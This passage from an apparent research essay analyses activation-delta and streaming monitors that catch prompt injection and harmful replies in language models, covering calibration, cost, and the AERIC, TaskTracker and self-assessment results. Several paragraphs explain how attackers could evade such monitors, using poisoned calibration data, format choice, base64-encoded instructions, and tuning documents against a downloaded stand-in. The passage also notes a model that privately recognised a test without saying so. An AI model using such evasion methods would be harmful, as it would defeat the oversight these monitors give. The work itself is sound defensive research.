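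The threshold is also less reliable when the local sample is small. With 200 harmless documents, a 1% target puts the threshold at about the second-highest score. If the documents are independent, the true false-positive rate has a 90% chance of being between 0.2% and 2.4%. With 10,000 documents, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%. Documents that share a template or come from the same conversation provide less information than the same number of independent documents.

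Unlabelled traffic may also contain attacks. If 1% of the calibration documents are poisoned and the operator allows alarms on only 0.1% of documents, the threshold will miss about nine tenths of the attacks, even if every attack scores higher than every clean document. A person should therefore check the highest-scoring documents before using them to set the threshold.

A single threshold may still be wrong for every kind of document in a mixed service. If half the traffic never triggers an alarm and the other half triggers one 2% of the time, the overall rate is 1%, but the threshold is too strict for one half and too lenient for the other. Separate thresholds for emails, web pages and chat logs would help. Fomin's classifier easily identified the source of a prompt, which suggests that a monitor could sort documents automatically. But an attacker who controls the document can also choose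 its format, and would have a reason to pick one with a high threshold.

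## What does it take to run such a monitor, and what is it used for?

A service that runs its own model can compute an activation delta with very little extra computation if both readings come from processing the model has to do anyway. Adding text to the input to make the two readings easier to compare requires more computation.

### Readings from the ordinary pass

A model has to process the user's task and then the document before it can reply. The monitor can copy the state at the end of each and take the difference. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that this needs no extra pass. For a layer with 4,096 numbers at half precision, a stored copy of the state takes up about 8 kilobytes. A linear probe then needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion to process one token.

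The monitor can read both states from the model's ordinary pass only if the task comes before the document, as TaskTracker assumes. If an application puts the document first, no state in that pass contains the task without the document, so the monitor needs a separate pass over the task. The monitor only has to run when outside material arrives, so follow-up questions about the same web page don't trigger more checks.

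Training the detector takes much more compute. Computing the activations for the whole TaskTracker dataset took 36 to 96 hours per model on up to four high-end GPUs, and training the embedding network took another 12 hours. For a linear probe, 5% of the training data was nearly enough. Computing activations for that much data would take about two to five hours if the time scales with the number of examples, which is manageable even if every model update requires a new probe.

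### Why a closing prompt is cheaper

As a model processes text, it stores two vectors per token at each layer, a key and a value, in the KV cache. Later tokens use these vectors in their attention steps. Adding text at the end leaves the cache valid, but adding it at the front changes the activations at the tokens that follow, so the model has to process the whole input again.

TaskTracker's eliciting template puts text before and after the input, so its two readings can't reuse the computation from the ordinary pass. Suppose the task has 40 tokens, the document 860 and the template 50. The ordinary pass processes 900 tokens. The template adds a short pass of 90 tokens and a long one of 950, which more than doubles the number of tokens processed. If the whole template came at the end, the model would process it once after the task and once after the document, adding only 100 tokens. The service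 would discard the template tokens after each reading, so they wouldn't affect the reply.

Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest this closing prompt but don't test it. A detector trained with the wrapped template would probably need retraining, because the readings would come from a different context. I would first try the version with no added text, because linear probes did about as well without the template on the one model the researchers tested.

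The service can also run the detector while the model writes its reply, which avoids most of the delay. This suits agents, because the check only has to finish before the agent sends an email or makes a payment. In a chat window, the user might read part of a compromised reply before the detector flags it.

### Generating an assessment or calling a second model

Reading 100 tokens takes much less time than generating 100. The model can process input tokens together, but each generated token depends on the previous one and needs its own pass through the layers.

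*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, estimates that using a second model of comparable ability to read everything could double the cost of running a model, while activation probes add almost nothing. That estimate is for probes in general, not for deltas. The digest also reports that combining probes with a classifier can reduce both cost and errors. For example, if a probe referred 5% of conversations to a second model as expensive as the first, the average cost would rise by about 5% instead of 100%.

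*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses generated text to monitor conversations. The company adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking for a safety assessment of the conversation. The conversation is already in the KV cache, so the only extra computation is processing the instruction and generating a few tokens. Unlike a delta, the assessment gives a reviewer the type of harm, a priority for human review, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation.

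At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, which can also be wrong. Anthropic has used the method since June 2026, and Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

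Self-assessment checks for misuse by the user rather than injected instructions, but it is a serious alternative to a delta monitor with a closing prompt because both process a short added text on top of a cached conversation. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue for reading the activations instead because generated text might conceal an injected instruction, especially if the model is already following that instruction. However, they couldn't get any of their models to hide an injected instruction when asked to list the requests in its input.

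### AERIC's single pass

*AERIC* (2026) tests how much a monitor can do with no extra pass at all. It looks for harmful content in the model's own reply, particularly harm that depends on context, such as bad medical advice in a supportive tone. Before the reply begins, the monitor stores a vector $p$ that summarises the model's hidden states for the prompt. At each generated token $t$ it then combines three scores:

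$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t$$

The hazard score $f_t$ estimates whether harmful text will begin within the next 16 tokens. The support score $c_t$ measures evidence that the reply is safe, so that an emotional but responsible answer doesn't set off an alarm. The residual score $r_t$ uses the difference between the current state and the stored summary,

$$r_t = w \cdot (h_t - p) + b$$

and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how much the support and residual scores count. All three scores are linear, with 387 trained numbers between them.

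The monitor smooths the combined score with a running average,

$$m_t = 0.3\,g_t + 0.7\,m_{t-1}$$

and raises an alarm when $m_t$ reaches a threshold, which was about 1.39 for Qwen3 8B. If the average is at zero and one token scores 4, it rises to 1.2, which isn't enough. A second token with the same score brings it to 2.04 and sets off the alarm. Unlike CUSUM, a running average doesn't keep accumulating weak evidence, so a steady score of 1.3 would never trigger an alarm, however long it lasted.

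The weights $w$ come from pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt. Training penalises the monitor unless the unsafe reply scores higher by at least 1:

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - r(h^{\text{unsafe}} - p) + r(h^{\text{safe}} - p)\big)$$

Both replies have the same $p$, so it cancels, and the penalty is the same with or without the subtraction. As with any linear probe on deltas, the subtraction only affects comparisons between different prompts, much like giving each prompt its own threshold.

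The study measured what each score contributed on Qwen3 8B, using two collections of replies. DiaSafety contains dialogue in which safety often depends on context, and Harmful Advice contains good and bad advice. The AUCs were:

| Scores used | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 0.684 | 0.687 |
| Hazard and support | 0.699 | 0.843 |
| Hazard, support and residual | 0.714 | 0.858 |

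The residual score adds only 0.015 on each collection. Even that gain may not come from subtraction, because the comparison doesn't include a version of the residual score without $p$.

Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate 4-billion-parameter model that checks text as it arrives, had AUCs of 0.683 and 0.822 on the two collections. AERIC did better on both, but the 95% intervals overlap. These AUCs use the smoothed score at the end of a finished reply, when the last ten tokens have about 97% of the weight, so they don't measure early warning.

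The study tested early warning by giving Qwen3 8B and a small Gemma 4 model two collections of harmful requests, with instructions to answer without refusing. AERIC raised an alarm within 64 tokens for 47% to 74% of the requests, depending on the model and collection, compared with 7% to 33% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The comparison gives AERIC an advantage because its threshold allowed false alarms on up to 10% of safe replies in the calibration data, while Qwen3Guard-Stream used its built-in threshold.

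Between 74% and 93% of the AERIC alarms raised within the first 64 tokens of a reply came by the eighth token. Few replies contain much content by then, so the monitor was probably responding mostly to the prompt. A probe that read only the prompt might have done nearly as well.

Harmful replies are rare in ordinary use, so a false-alarm rate of 10% is also too high for a monitor that interrupts replies. Lowering the false-alarm limit to 5% reduced the share of harmful calibration replies caught within 16 tokens from 90% to 77% for Qwen, and from 79% to 68% for Gemma. The two collections contain no harmless requests, so they can't show whether the false-alarm rate stayed near 10% on new material.

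The saving in time is much clearer. On 63 harmful requests, with replies of up to 64 tokens, the average delays were:

| Monitor | Added delay |
|---|---|
| AERIC | 2.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, at every token | 79.4% |
| ShieldGemma 9B, every 8 tokens | 158.7% |
| WildGuard, every 8 tokens | 216.7% |

AERIC's 2.3% overhead was about 27 milliseconds per reply. Its developers describe it as a risk signal, not a complete policy, because it doesn't determine what should happen after an alarm. Stopping a reply halfway can confuse the user, and a false alarm could cut off someone who needs help. A service could instead ask a clarifying question, refer the conversation to a person, or change the activations directly, as activation capping does.

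### Running a smaller open model as a stand-in

Running such a monitor requires access to the model's internals. A company that builds an application on a closed model usually receives text, and sometimes token probabilities, but not activations. Only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can compute a delta for such a model.

A possible workaround is to give the same task and document to an open model and compute the delta there. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose something similar for a different problem. A detector may stop working when a developer fine-tunes the main model, so they suggest keeping a second, stable model just for detection, and note that it could be smaller. They don't test the idea.

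But the delta then measures the stand-in's reaction rather than the main model's. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that which instructions matter depends on the model, and give the example of text in base64, an encoding that only some models can decode reliably. If an attacker encodes an instruction this way, a small stand-in might process it as meaningless characters while the main model decodes and obeys it. False alarms are also likely, since a stand-in that is easily distracted by instructions in chat logs would flag documents that the main model handles correctly.

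A stand-in model is therefore closer to a text classifier that uses activations. It could still work well, particularly if TaskTracker mostly detects text that resembles an instruction, which many models probably represent. But it lacks access to the state of the model that is about to act, which is the main advantage of an activation monitor. Oldfield and colleagues had success with transcripts, but they fed them back to the same model.

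The stand-in also has to process every document itself, since it can't reuse the main model's cache. The extra computation may be acceptable for a small model that never generates text. Security is a bigger concern, because an attacker who guesses which open model the service uses can download it and adjust a document until the delta looks normal. To test the idea properly, one would record whether the closed model followed each injected instruction and check whether the stand-in's delta predicted this better than an ordinary text classifier did.

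### What developers have put into use

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the company's deployed detector, Prompt Shields, as a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. The article lists TaskTracker, which Microsoft researchers developed, under "Foundational research", among projects it calls the basis for the next generation of defences. So in July 2025 Microsoft was treating activation deltas as research and had not deployed them for protection, although this may have changed.

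The same article helps explain why even a good delta monitor would have a limited role there. A delta monitor can only make an attack less likely. Microsoft distinguishes such defences from those that guarantee a particular attack will fail, and prefers the guarantees where it can get them. For instance, it has blocked one way for an injected instruction to send out private data, through the web address of an image. This protection works even when every detector misses the injection.

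The company also ran a public competition, LLMail-Inject, in which more than 800 people tried to get past defences against injected instructions, and released over 370,000 of their prompts. The defences included TaskTracker, according to Abdelnabi and colleagues. These prompts would test a delta monitor much harder than the handwritten evasion attempts in the original study.

Anthropic uses activations in production, but that isn't evidence that it compares them before and after an input. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the company wants monitors that use activations because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads only text may therefore miss more. Some of Anthropic's production monitors now rely on tools that translate internal activity into words, but Lindsey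 says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced one such tool. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The tool describes one state at a time. A monitor could compare its descriptions from before and after each document, but generating them would take far more computation than subtracting two vectors.
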